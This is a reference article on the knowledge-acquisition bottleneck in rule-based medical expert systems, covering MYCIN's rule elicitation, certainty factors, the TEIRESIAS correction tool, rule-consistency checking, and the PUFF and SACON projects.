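# The Knowledge-Acquisition Bottleneck in Medical Expert Systems

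## What a rule-based medical expert system needs from its specialists

A medical expert system is a computer program that gives specialist-level advice about a patient by applying stored medical knowledge to the facts of the case. In a rule-based system, most of that knowledge is stored as rules of the form "if these findings hold, then conclude this". Researchers at Stanford University built some of the best-known early examples in the 1970s, including MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating infections. Such a program can reason only with the knowledge people have put into it. Its developers had to find a willing specialist, work out with that person how he or she reached decisions, turn the answers into formal rules, and correct the rules when they led to bad advice. This work is called knowledge acquisition, whether the knowledge comes from people, texts or data, and its slowness is known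 as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Researchers were still looking for ways round it in 2026, by then with language models.

### The parts and the people

Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, describe an expert system as having two main parts. The knowledge base stores rules or disease descriptions, and the inference engine applies them to a patient's data. The system also has a user interface and, often, smaller programs that explain a conclusion or help someone edit the rules. Buchanan and Shortliffe point out that few medical problems have an algorithm, a procedure guaranteed to reach the right answer, that is both valid and practical. Physicians therefore rely on rules of thumb as well as physiology, and rules of thumb make up a large share of the knowledge base.

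An invented rule shows how the parts work together:

*If the patient's haemoglobin is below normal, and the red blood cells are smaller than normal, and the ferritin is below 30 micrograms per litre, then conclude that the patient has iron-deficiency anaemia.*

Ferritin is a blood protein whose level reflects the body's iron stores. Suppose a family doctor enters the results of a 67-year-old man: haemoglobin well under the normal range, small red cells, and a ferritin of 9. The inference engine compares each result with the matching condition. All three conditions hold, so the engine adds "iron-deficiency anaemia" to the facts about this patient. Under another rule in the knowledge base, if a man over 50 has iron-deficiency anaemia, the doctor should look for bleeding in the gut. The patient now meets that rule's conditions, so the advice appears on the doctor's screen.

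This reasoning from data to conclusions is called forward chaining. An engine can also work backward. It starts from a goal, such as deciding whether this man needs an examination of the gut, finds the rules that end in that conclusion, and prompts the doctor for any missing facts. MYCIN worked mostly backward, so a consultation consisted largely of questions to the doctor.

A specialist supplied all the medical knowledge in the example, choosing those three findings from the dozens on a laboratory report and setting the cut-off at 30. In many systems the specialist also has to supply a number for how strongly the findings support the conclusion. The invented rule is also incomplete. Inflammation raises ferritin, so a patient with active rheumatoid arthritis can be short of iron with a ferritin of 70. A haematologist looking at that patient would probably allow for this without effort, but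 might never think to mention it when asked for "the rule for iron deficiency", and the inference engine cannot supply the missing exception.

The specialist, whom many authors call the "domain expert", is the clinician whose knowledge goes into the system. The knowledge engineer questions the specialist and turns the answers into a knowledge base. Elicitation is the process of getting knowledge out of a person by interview, observation, sorting tasks or discussion of cases. In Buchanan and Shortliffe's scheme, engineers help specialists build a system that other people routinely use for advice. This division is awkward because a haematologist, for example, has to give up hours to help build a system that advises family doctors.

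### Feigenbaum's bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist in the Stanford group that produced MYCIN, called the acquisition of domain knowledge, or knowledge of a subject area, "the bottleneck problem in the building of applications-oriented intelligent agents" in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977). The field soon called these agents expert systems. Feigenbaum was writing about chemistry, and he gave the bottleneck as one reason why the group had built META-DENDRAL, a program that examined recorded measurements of known molecules and derived rules for how molecules break apart in a laboratory instrument. Deriving rules automatically from recorded or simulated cases is called rule induction. Feigenbaum was therefore already proposing an alternative to interviewing specialists when he described the bottleneck, and in some tests META-DENDRAL reproduced rules that the group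 had earlier obtained from its chemists.

One of the two convictions behind the word "bottleneck" was that a program's competence comes mainly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from clever inference. Feigenbaum argued that the same is true of people, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. PUFF, the group's program for interpreting lung-function tests, illustrated the point. Its builders removed the infection rules from MYCIN and kept the inference engine, an arrangement that engineers later called a shell. They could reuse the engine at once, but they had to develop new rules with a lung specialist.

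Feigenbaum also believed that a specialist's knowledge consists mostly of "good guesses" and "good practice", and that it is private. Specialists cannot share it, however willing they are, because each "knows more than he is aware of knowing." Textbooks do not contain it, he argued, which is why doctors have to serve an internship under someone who has already mastered the craft. He was nonetheless optimistic that a second person could bring this knowledge to light by painstakingly analysing the specialist's performance on a large number of specific problems, and that specialists could sometimes do so themselves.

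Feigenbaum wrote from experience as a builder of expert systems, and drew the case studies from one laboratory because he knew its work best. His account does not measure how much a specialist leaves out, so builders of expert systems turned to psychology for that.

### Why specialists cannot simply dictate their rules

Knowledge that a person uses reliably but cannot put into words is tacit knowledge. Mark Musen, who worked on medical computing at Stanford, set out the psychological account of how it arises. According to Musen (1989), in *Automated Support for Building and Extending Expert Models*, people acquire a cognitive skill in roughly three stages:

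- In the cognitive stage the learner finds out, from instruction or by watching others, which action suits which circumstances, and often rehearses the information in words. A medical student with a blood count might mutter "small cells, so think of iron".
- In the associative stage the learner practises those connections and gets feedback. The verbal rehearsal begins to drop away and performance becomes fluent.
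- In the autonomous stage the person acts correctly without conscious thought. The senior haematologist glances down a column of figures and has the answer.

The haematologist may still be able to recite what he or she learned as a student, but the skill he or she now uses every day is different, and repeated practice has made it inaccessible to introspection. The most valuable knowledge for an expert system is therefore often the knowledge that specialists are least able to describe. The psychologist Paul Johnson called this the paradox of expertise in 1983.

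As part of a study of diagnosis, Johnson enrolled in classes at the University of Minnesota Medical School and watched one of the teachers care for patients on the wards. What the professor did with patients seemed to contradict what the professor taught. When Johnson raised this, the professor agreed at once, saying, "I don't know how I actually do diagnosis". Because students still needed to be taught something, the professor made up plausible ways of doing the task and hoped that the students would turn them into effective ones.

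This is one anecdote about one teacher, and this professor at least knew that the lectures were inventions. Musen warns that people rarely know where their tacit knowledge begins. When asked how they reached a decision, they give a sincere and believable answer that may be wrong. Following Johnson, Musen calls the believable account a reconstructed method and the one the specialist really uses an authentic method. Reconstructed methods are hard to spot because whole professions endorse them and fill textbooks with them. Even when an interview agrees perfectly with a textbook, the knowledge engineer may have recorded only the reconstructed method.

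Much of the experimental backing comes from the social psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who proposed in *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* that people usually explain their own judgments by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as a stranger would, rather than by remembering the process. Nisbett and a colleague, Bellows, tested this idea with a long job application in which they varied five things, including the applicant's looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. Participants read the application, rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how much each of the five things had swayed them. A separate group guessed how such things would sway a person, without seeing the application.

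For ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows what is supposed to count, the participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' reports were close to worthless, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of insight only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess. A similar test could apply to elicitation, where an interview is worthwhile if it yields something that a well-read engineer would not have written unaided. Nisbett and Wilson also expected explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes after the decision, which is a reason to question specialists about a case in front of them.

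None of those participants were specialists judging matters in their own field. The stockbroker study comes closer. According to Musen, Slovic and Lichtenstein reported in 1971 that stockbrokers had rated how much various factors influenced their investment decisions. A regression analysis, a statistical method that estimates from a series of decisions how much each factor influenced them, gave a second set of weights that agreed poorly with the first. The brokers with more years of experience described their own weighting less accurately, as the paradox of expertise would predict. The literature has relied heavily on this result, perhaps too heavily. The finding quite possibly comes from an experiment of the same period in Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman's *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*. They asked readers to treat the experiment as "a methodological illustration"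 because of the limits of their sample and of the cases.

Musen also cites a 1980 study in which Michalski and Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. Plant pathologists had supplied one set in interviews, and a rule-induction program had derived the other from a library of cases. The program's rules agreed with the pathologists' own diagnoses more often than the pathologists' rules did.

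Newer work suggests that introspection can be more accurate. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much each attribute had counted. The researchers also estimated these weights by fitting mathematical models to each person's choices. The average correlation between the reports and the models' estimates was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Outsiders who had seen all the same choices were less accurate than the people who had made them, so the reports involved more than guesswork.

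Morris and colleagues also criticized the research of the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds the results. Only 40% of their own participants did so. The rest took shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute. Ordinary regression makes the same assumption as the older research, so part of the brokers' apparent lack of insight may have come from the method. Other recent results are less encouraging. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024), a study of how parents choose schools, found that the weights parents stated had an average correlation of only 0.52 with the weights their choices revealed, within the usual range of 0.40 to 0.70 for such research.

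It is uncertain how much of this applies to haematologists. Choosing a film has no correct answer, and few people do it thousands of times under supervision. The experimenters also gave participants a list of attributes, whereas a specialist in an interview has to think of them and may forget one, such as inflammation, which is the kind of error at issue. The evidence supports treating a specialist's stated rules as a first draft to be tested against that specialist's decisions about actual patients, though it no longer supports the strong claim that people have no idea how they decide.

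### Building a model together

The usual account of knowledge acquisition is wrong if specialists do not already have finished rules in their heads. In that account, expertise passes from the specialist through the engineer to the machine, and the engineer is the bottleneck because engineers know little medicine. The obvious fix is then to remove the engineer. In 1976 Randall Davis wrote a program called TEIRESIAS so that physicians could correct MYCIN's rules themselves, but they never used it. About twenty more tools followed, most with the same aim. Musen reports that by 1989 none had replaced the people who help specialists build and maintain working systems.

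Musen replied that there is no transfer of knowledge to speed up. The specialist and the engineer each begin with a rough mental model of how the specialist solves problems. The specialist's model is partly reconstructed, and the engineer's is naive. Both people revise their models as they work, and the models converge because they have to commit to something fixed that both can inspect, normally the growing knowledge base, and because they keep finding errors in it through test cases. The result resembles a scientific theory of how a professional behaves. It only approximates the specialist's reasoning and may perform less well than the specialist, but other people can read it, extend it and pass it on.

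The work then has two phases. First, the builders agree on a task model, which describes the kind of problem the system solves, the facts it needs and the steps it takes. For the anaemia program, they would have to decide whether it names a cause or only advises on referral, whether it looks at one blood test or a series, and what it does when nobody has measured the ferritin. Then they extend the model with specific content, such as rules for vitamin B12 deficiency or kidney disease. Musen thought that a specialist working alone with a good tool could often extend the model, but creating it also required an engineer.

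The failure of the tools fits this view but does not prove it, since doctors may avoid a program because it is awkward to use, and Musen was building software based on the modelling premise at the time. The older accounts give the view some support. Feigenbaum wrote of wanting to "transfer" an expert's rules to programs, but the sessions behind PUFF sound much more like modelling. The lung specialist was sometimes surprised or frustrated when wrong diagnoses followed logically from the rules produced so far.

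### Where the hours go

The expense of all this has at least three causes, which respond to different remedies.

Specialists are few, and their patients come first. Feigenbaum's list of a knowledge engineer's practical worries includes "How to find and fascinate an Expert" and how much commitment to hope for once the expert has agreed. Part of his advice was to make quick progress that the expert could see. Buchanan and Shortliffe likewise say that MYCIN's physicians stayed interested because they could see the consequences of their rules in a working prototype at each meeting.

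Specialists find much of their knowledge hard to state, for the reasons the psychologists investigated. Even a specialist with a free month would need cases, questions and corrections to put it into words.

An engineer also has to translate what the specialist can put into words. "I'd take the ferritin with a pinch of salt if she's inflamed" is clear to a colleague. To turn it into rules, the engineer must find out which test shows inflammation, above what level, what the new cut-off for ferritin should be, and what to conclude when nobody has done the test. That one sentence becomes several rules and a new item on the data-entry screen. Musen regarded translating authentic reasoning into the rule languages of the day, without the languages distorting it, as an unsolved problem. Training more engineers would ease this part of the work but would not increase the number of haematologists.

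A simple sum keeps these costs in view. It is this reference's own device for comparing projects and does not come from the literature:

H = M + n·r + u·y

H is the total work in person-hours, where a person-hour is one person working for one hour. M is the time the builders spend agreeing on the task model. n is the number of rules, and r is the average time each one adds, including discussion, encoding and testing. Maintenance, which means correcting and extending the knowledge base after it is first built, takes u hours a year for the y years the system is in use. The sum is crude because rules differ in size, a late rule may interfere with earlier ones and so take longer than average, and builders often have to revisit the task model halfway through.

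Specialist hours and engineer hours should be listed in separate columns because they differ in price and scarcity. Project reports often combine them. PUFF is an exception, with less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than 20 weeks of engineers' work reported separately. The figures below are invented and describe an anaemia system with 200 rules that is used for five years.

| | Specialist hours | Engineer hours | Merged |
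|---|---|---|---|
| Task model (M) | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 200 rules (n·r) | 200 × 0.5 = 100 | 200 × 2 = 400 | 500 |
| Five years' maintenance (u·y) | 20 × 5 = 100 | 30 × 5 = 150 | 250 |
| Total (H) | 230 | 610 | 840 |

An editing tool that halved the engineer's time per rule would cut the merged total from 840 hours to 640 and leave the specialist's share at 230. A tool that let the specialist enter every rule without an engineer, at an hour per rule, would cut the total further, to 540, but raise the specialist's share to 330. A hospital with only one haematologist may not be able to spare the extra 100 hours.

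## How MYCIN's rules were drawn from infectious-disease physicians

Two Stanford physicians initially supplied MYCIN's knowledge of infections: Stanley Cohen, who headed clinical pharmacology, and Stanton Axline of the infectious-disease division. Axline later brought in fellows training in infectious disease. Edward Shortliffe, the knowledge engineer, was also a medical student, so engineers' ignorance of medicine was probably less of a problem than in most such projects. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the group first planned a program that would watch the hospital's prescriptions and warn of unsuitable antibiotics. They realised that such a program would have to be expert in choosing antibiotics, and decided to build a consultation program instead.

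### Talking about difficult patients

*The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a retrospective chapter in *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), reports that Cohen and Axline were not used to dissecting their own reasoning when the interviews began. The team found it "totally useless" to ask them to "tell us all that you know." Textbooks were little easier to use. The team had first tried to store the knowledge as a network of linked concepts, but struggled to turn even a page or two of a medical textbook into a network rich enough to be useful.

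The team made progress by discussing particular patients who were hard to diagnose or treat. The engineers pressed the physicians to justify each question they would ask and each decision they would make. The justifications yielded what the team called "nuggets", single inferences that the physicians recognised as relevant, and the engineers wrote each one as a rule. For example, MYCIN's Rule 156 gives reasons for suspecting the bacterium *E. coli* in a patient's blood, and requires that the patient has not recently had a procedure on the urinary tract. A physician would be unlikely to mention that condition in a general account of *E. coli*, but might well ask about such a procedure when considering a real patient, and could then explain why it mattered.

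Physicians asked to justify a decision may still reconstruct a plausible method that differs from the one they actually use. The team guarded against this mainly by running the rules. Cohen and Axline could read and criticise each rule, and see what the program concluded when it chained that rule to others they had supplied.

### What one rule required

van Melle (1978), in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints Rule 036 both in LISP, the programming language of the project, and in the program's own stiff English. In plainer English it reads:

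*If the organism is Gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is Bacteroides.*

The Gram stain is a dye test that divides most bacteria into two groups. A laboratory can report an organism's stain and shape before it can identify the organism, and a doctor treating a severe infection often has to choose a drug before then. The physician behind Rule 036 had to pick out the rule's three observations, name the organism they suggest, and say how strongly they suggest it.

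The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly the findings support or count against the conclusion. A value of 1 means that the conclusion is certainly true, and −1 that it is certainly false. In the 1974 version of MYCIN, the person entering a rule typed a number from 1 to 10, and the program converted it. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, explains what the physicians had to estimate. They had to judge how much more strongly they believed the conclusion once they knew the findings. For evidence in favour, the certainty factor roughly corresponds to

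CF = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

where P(h) is the probability of the conclusion before the findings are known and P(h|e) is its probability afterwards. If a physician thought that 20% of comparable infections were due to *Bacteroides*, and that the figure rose to 68% among those with the three findings, the certainty factor would be 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.6. A rise from 50% to 80% gives 0.6 as well. The number measures how much of the remaining doubt the findings remove.

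In practice the physicians' numbers also reflected the consequences of leaving an infection untreated. A physician might give a dangerous organism a higher number because failing to treat it could kill the patient. The team preferred separate numbers for likelihood and consequences, but found that this needed more precision than the physicians were "willing or able to supply." The team later accepted that its attempt to justify certainty factors by probability theory was flawed, and came to regard them as rules of thumb.

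When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive certainty factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x). Two rules at 0.1 each gave 0.19. MYCIN disregarded conclusions with a factor of 0.2 or less, so those two rules alone could not add an organism to its list of possible causes. The physicians sometimes chose numbers with this threshold in mind, so they had to know something about the program as well as about infections.

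The numbers did not have to be exact. When the team varied them, it found that the difference between 0.7 and 0.8 hardly mattered and that physicians needed only four or five levels of strength. Physicians still had trouble choosing a level for a rule on its own, so some preferred to see existing rules with similar findings or conclusions and place the new one among them. *Knowledge Engineering*, another of the book's retrospective chapters, prints a rule from 1974 that has the same three findings as Rule 036 and adds that the organism came from the blood and probably entered the body through the gut. The person entering that rule rated its certainty at 9 out of 10. By comparison, 0.6 looks reasonable for the three laboratory findings alone.

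The team had expected physicians to be able to write a new rule without looking at the others and without learning how the program used it, but it had to qualify both expectations. According to van Melle, newcomers often had trouble with the program's backward reasoning from goals, although they soon learned to frame their knowledge to suit it. Some said that writing rules had made their decisions more consistent. That would benefit the specialist, but it also means that writing the rules may have changed the expertise they were supposed to record.

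### The working cycle

Once the team had settled on a framework for the problem, most of the work followed a cycle, which *Knowledge Engineering* sets out in six steps. The physician told the engineer which rules to add or change, and the engineer made the changes. The engineer then ran old cases to check whether the new rules had spoiled earlier results, and discussed any problems with the physician. If the old cases came out well, the physician tried new ones until something went wrong, and the cycle began again. They stopped when the program had handled a substantial number of new cases without trouble.

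The team considered this cycle one of the main reasons expert systems took so long to build, and wrote software to shorten it. One program ran a library of test cases overnight and recorded how the latest changes had altered the advice. This saved the engineer much of the checking, but the physician still had to judge whether the new advice was better.

Much of the time went to work outside this cycle, particularly in the early years. The engineers reprogrammed MYCIN to handle new kinds of knowledge, talked with the physicians about how they saw infectious disease as a whole, and sometimes rethought the program's approach. In the sum introduced earlier, the cycle counts toward r, the time per rule, and much of this other work counts toward M, the time spent agreeing on the task model. The knowledge base eventually held between 450 and 500 rules, with about 1,000 further facts in tables.

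The program recorded who had written each rule and could store a justification and references to the literature. But when more physicians joined, the team had no tool for reconciling specialists who used different concepts. Its best solution was to make one person "czar" of the knowledge base, responsible for keeping it coherent.

### How TEIRESIAS handled a correction

Randall Davis, a computer scientist on the MYCIN project, wrote TEIRESIAS to give physicians much of the help they would otherwise need from a programmer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) compares the physician to a teacher who sets a student problems, watches for mistakes and corrects them. Physicians would struggle to answer a question such as "What should I know about the patient?", so TEIRESIAS showed them a case that MYCIN had got wrong, with the facts and the reasoning, and they had only to supply what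 MYCIN lacked.

Davis prints a complete session, dated 18 December 1975. The patient has bacteraemia, an infection of the blood, and MYCIN has listed *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as likely organisms. The user, in the role of the physician, replies that *Pseudomonas* does not belong on the list and that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus* are missing. TEIRESIAS offers to guide the search for the error, and the user accepts.

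The search begins with the organism that MYCIN wrongly included. TEIRESIAS displays the rule that produced it, Rule 184. This rule gives weak support (0.3) to *Pseudomonas* if the organism is a Gram-negative rod able to live with or without oxygen and its category is unknown. The user considers the rule correct but says it should not have applied here, because MYCIN should have worked out the organism's category, Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

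TEIRESIAS then looks for rules that could have reached that conclusion and displays two, marking the condition that failed in each. One covers meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, in babies up to about two months old. The other covers infections caught in hospital. The physician says that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied to this patient, so a rule must be missing. The physician's task is now to state a rule that fits this patient and identifies the organism as one of the Enterobacteriaceae, rather than to discuss bacteraemia in general.

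The user types a rule saying that if the infection is a primary bacteraemia and the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, then the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, with a certainty of 0.8. TEIRESIAS matches key words against the terms already in MYCIN's rules. It misreads both conditions and turns them into four, one of which is that the patient caught the infection in hospital. The user corrects the rule with a simple editor, at one point deleting a condition by mistake and restoring it.

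TEIRESIAS next compares the new rule with a "rule model", a statistical summary of existing rules on the same subject. The program builds these models by counting which findings tend to occur together. The model for this subject comes from six rules. Those that mention the type of infection and the site of the sample usually also mention the portal of entry, the route by which the organism got into the body. The new rule does not, so TEIRESIAS proposes adding a condition that the organism entered through the gut, the probable route in this patient's record. The user agrees. The program also points out that similar rules usually name a particular organism as well as a category, but the user declines to add one.

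Finally, the user types a reason for the new rule, which TEIRESIAS stores with the author's name, the date and the case. Davis included this step because the project's specialists had sometimes found an old rule that made little sense and wondered why anyone had written it. TEIRESIAS then reruns the case, and the results now include the two missing organisms and no longer include *Pseudomonas*. The new rule corrects all three errors because it establishes the category, which blocks Rule 184 and allows another rule to suggest *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

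The session is a real run of the program, but the correction was staged. Davis had created the error by deleting a rule, which he chose because restoring it would demonstrate many of the program's features. The stored record lists the new rule's author as "Dr. Davis". The session shows that the method works for someone who knows the program thoroughly, but not that Cohen or Axline could have done the same.

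The user made about 35 separate entries to add one rule, and about 15 of them corrected the program's interpretation of two short lines of English. An engineer who knew the vocabulary would probably have understood those lines at once.

The suggestion about the gut also carries a risk. An experienced physician might have forgotten the portal of entry, so the reminder could be useful. But the suggestion named the gut because that was the portal in the patient under discussion, and Davis acknowledged that the proper condition might be broader. Agreeing to a reasonable suggestion is easier than working out where a rule should stop applying, and a physician who agrees too readily will end up with a rule fitted to one patient.

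Davis acknowledged other limits. The rule models assume that the existing rules are correct and are a good guide to future ones, and where they are not, the program may "continue stubbornly down the wrong path." Users could look for gaps by having TEIRESIAS list the subjects with the fewest or weakest rules, but it could not determine how many rules a subject needed. Most importantly, adding one rule at a time suits a knowledge base that is nearly complete. Davis assumed that the builders had already chosen and tested the framework, so TEIRESIAS could reduce the time spent on each rule but could do almost nothing about the time spent on the task model.

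### Searching the rules for gaps and contradictions

TEIRESIAS needed a case that had gone wrong. A knowledge base can contain errors that no test case has exposed, and a program can find some of these by comparing the rules with one another. EMYCIN, the shell made from MYCIN, compared each new rule with existing rules on the same subject. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, describe a more systematic checker. They built it for ONCOCIN, a later Stanford program that advised on cancer treatment. It looked for four faults:

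- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so whenever it applies the other does too.
- A missing rule: a situation calls for a conclusion and no rule supplies one.

The checker gathered all the rules that set the same quantity in the same context and listed the findings they used. It then made a table of every combination of those findings and marked which rules applied to each. In one example, the rules set the dose of Cytoxan within a combination of cancer drugs. They depended on whether the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of treatment, and whether it was the first cycle after substantial radiation. These three yes-or-no findings gave the table eight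 rows. The checker found one pair of redundant rules, one pair in conflict, and two rows with no rule. One of the empty rows covered patients in their first cycle whose blood counts called for a lower dose and who had not just had radiation. The program could draft the conditions of the missing rule, but a cancer specialist had to supply the dose.

Suwa and colleagues ran the checker while building ONCOCIN, and it found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, generally because someone had attached a rule to the wrong context. The specialists and engineers found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules.

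Only a conflict is always an error. Some empty rows describe impossible patients, such as pregnant men, and a specialist has to dismiss them. Subsumption can be deliberate in a program that weighs evidence, because the more detailed rule may add a little support, but it can also make the program count the same evidence twice. For example, every organism that satisfies the five conditions of the 1974 rule for *Bacteroides* also satisfies the three in Rule 036. If both rules were in force, MYCIN would combine their certainty factors of 0.9 and 0.6 into 0.96. A physician who had meant 0.9 as the full weight of all five findings would have unknowingly overstated the case.

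The checker could look only for combinations of findings that the rules already mentioned. In the earlier example of iron deficiency, the haematologist forgot that inflammation raises ferritin. If no rule mentions inflammation, the table has no column for it, and every row may appear complete. A difficult case is still the most likely way to discover a consideration that the specialist never raised.

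### Could the physicians manage without an engineer?

TEIRESIAS should have relieved the bottleneck if the engineer was its cause, but Musen reported that the physicians never used the program, and its successors did not replace engineers either. *Knowledge Engineering* says more mildly that the infectious-disease specialists never used TEIRESIAS "routinely in its entirety". The team still called the experiment highly successful, because it showed that a specific case focuses a specialist's attention and because much of the program was incorporated into EMYCIN.

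The physicians' neglect of TEIRESIAS is weak evidence by itself. Davis finished his dissertation on the program in 1976, and by 1977 the project's medical collaborators were moving on and its medical funding had lapsed, so they had little time to adopt even a good new tool. The record of the later tools is stronger evidence, and so is the verdict of the Stanford team, which had spent years on such tools and had good reason to want them to succeed. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes the team's attempts to depend less on knowledge engineers as "largely unsuccessful".

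The team thought that specialists with little training could probably use the tools alone in very simple subjects. In more complex ones it noticed that "the amount of time experts can spend seems to shrink", just when the work demanded more of it. The team gives no measurements to support this impression, but it fits what TEIRESIAS required. The program took over some of the engineer's tasks, such as finding the faulty rule and translating the correction, but the physician still had to supervise the result. Even a perfect translator would have removed only part of the bottleneck, because someone first had to choose the vocabulary and structure of the knowledge base. *Knowledge Engineering* calls this the hardest part of the work and says that the team had underestimated how much a specialist needs to know about the whole system.

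### How good the advice was

The physicians and engineers produced a program that gave good advice. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, chosen from hospital records by a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods. For each case they collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and those of five Stanford infectious-disease faculty members, a fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer.

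The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members and 30% for the student. MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, which supports the claim that it did as well as the faculty members but is too small a margin to show that it did better. In all ten cases, MYCIN, three of the faculty members and the doctors who had treated the patients chose drugs that covered the organism eventually identified. The treating doctors had often prescribed more drugs than the patient needed.

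Yu and colleagues regarded the small number of cases as the study's main limitation. The raters had to read ten complex histories and judge 100 prescriptions, so testing the program also took up scarce specialist time. The result cannot be credited to the interviews alone, because the meningitis rules also drew on published case series and hundreds of patient records from three hospitals.

The team never carried out its plan to test MYCIN on the wards. A consultation involved typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, and the program ran only on computers that hospitals did not have. The team stopped work on the infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978, a year before the evaluation appeared in print.

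## Hours per rule in PUFF, SACON and CLOT

The Stanford group reused MYCIN's inference engine in other subjects through a shell called EMYCIN ("Essential MYCIN"). The shell also supplied a rule format, certainty factors, tools for entering and checking rules, and routines that explained the reasoning and answered questions in simple English.

EMYCIN removed most of the programming from a project, so the hours its users reported went mainly to knowledge acquisition. Someone still had to decide what the new system was for, list the findings it could ask about, give the permitted answers to each question, and write the rules that connected the findings to conclusions.

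### A lung laboratory's rules

PUFF, the lung-function program, was one of the first systems built this way. At Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, patients breathed into instruments that measured how much air their lungs held, how fast they could move it, and how well oxygen passed into the blood. A physiologist compared the results with the values expected in a healthy person and dictated a report. Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983) report in *PUFF* that the centre's physiologists had already tried to write a program for this job, but could not reduce their criteria to a straightforward algorithm and found it easier to state them as rules.

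By 1977 the program had 55 rules. The engineers had worked them out with one physiologist, using about 100 cases chosen to cover the range of lung diseases, and Feigenbaum reported that no medical textbook recorded them. In plainer English, one of them reads:

*If the patient has at least mild obstruction of the airways, and gases pass at least mildly too poorly between lungs and blood, and the total lung capacity is at least 110% of the predicted value, and the share of that air left after breathing out is at least 10 percentage points above the predicted share, then there is strong evidence (0.9) of emphysema.*

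Feigenbaum described the rules as partly public and partly private knowledge. Few lung doctors would be surprised that these four findings are linked to emphysema, so the physiologist's private contribution was more likely the cut-offs, the decision to require all four findings together, and the 0.9.

PUFF took less than 50 hours of the physiologist's time, or under an hour per rule. The subject matter helped keep this rate low. Aikins and colleagues explain that almost everything needed to interpret the tests came from one laboratory and was already in a computer, and that physiologists tended to word their reports similarly from patient to patient. The team had chosen the problem partly for these reasons, so PUFF's rate is favourable.

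The rate for PUFF is also for a prototype. EMYCIN ran on a large research computer at Stanford, so the team rewrote the rules in BASIC for the hospital's own machine. By 1983 the hospital version had 400 rules, compared with 64 in the EMYCIN version. Aikins and colleagues don't report how many hours the added rules took, but they mention that changing one rule sometimes altered the effect of others unexpectedly. Changes to one version were also sometimes difficult to make in the other.

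The time the physiologists spent on PUFF later saved them time, because checking a report was faster than dictating one. The hospital version had interpreted more than 4,000 cases since 1979, at about ten patients a day, and the physiologists accepted roughly 85% of its reports unchanged. Most of their edits only added a comparison with the patient's earlier visits, which PUFF could not make.

Aikins and colleagues tested PUFF on 144 new cases against two physiologists, the first of whom had supplied its knowledge and the second of whom came from another medical centre. They counted two diagnoses as agreeing if the severity differed by no more than one degree, except when one was "normal" and the other "mild". PUFF agreed with the first physiologist 96% of the time and with the second 89% of the time. The two physiologists agreed with each other 92% of the time.

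PUFF's own specialist diagnosed poor passage of gases between lungs and blood 53 times and PUFF did so 52 times, but the outside physiologist did so only 35 times. The engineers had captured one physiologist's judgement, including a readiness to make a diagnosis that a colleague would often have withheld. The comparison cannot show which physiologist was right.

### "Playing EMYCIN"

*Experience Using EMYCIN* (Bennett and Engelmore, 1981) reports on two further systems and divides the work of building them into three phases. One of them, SACON, is not medical but is a useful comparison because its builders used the same shell and estimated their hours. It advised engineers on using MARC, a program that simulates how structures such as aircraft wings and bridges behave under load. The engineers knew what they wanted to examine, but MARC offered a bewildering choice of methods, and learning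 to use them all well took about a year.

In the beginning phase, the expert does not know what an expert system can do and is not used to describing their own reasoning. The knowledge engineer knows little about the subject and relies on comparisons with earlier systems. Over several weeks they list the kinds of advice the program might give and choose a small part of the field. SACON's builders, for example, left out problems involving heat. The two then agree on the main factors and the order of the reasoning. Bennett and Engelmore call this the inference structure, and it forms the core of a task model. SACON's reasoning ran from the loads on each part of a structure to the stresses they caused, then to the ways the part might fail, the worst case for the whole structure, and a method of analysis.

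Most of the rules come in the middle phase. SACON's builders made their greatest progress when the knowledge engineer would "play EMYCIN" with the expert, acting out the program's backward reasoning by hand. The method would produce SACON's rule about metal fatigue, the weakening of metal under repeated loads, roughly as follows. The engineer, playing the program, asks how to tell whether fatigue is a danger. The expert names four conditions: the part is metal, the user can tolerate an error of 5% to 30%, the stress exceeds 0.9 on a standardised scale, and the load repeats between 1,000 and 10,000 times. The engineer then asks how the program could establish each one. Users can state the material, the tolerable error and the number of repetitions, so those become questions on the screen. The engineer can't expect users to know the stress, and so asks the expert for rules that estimate it.

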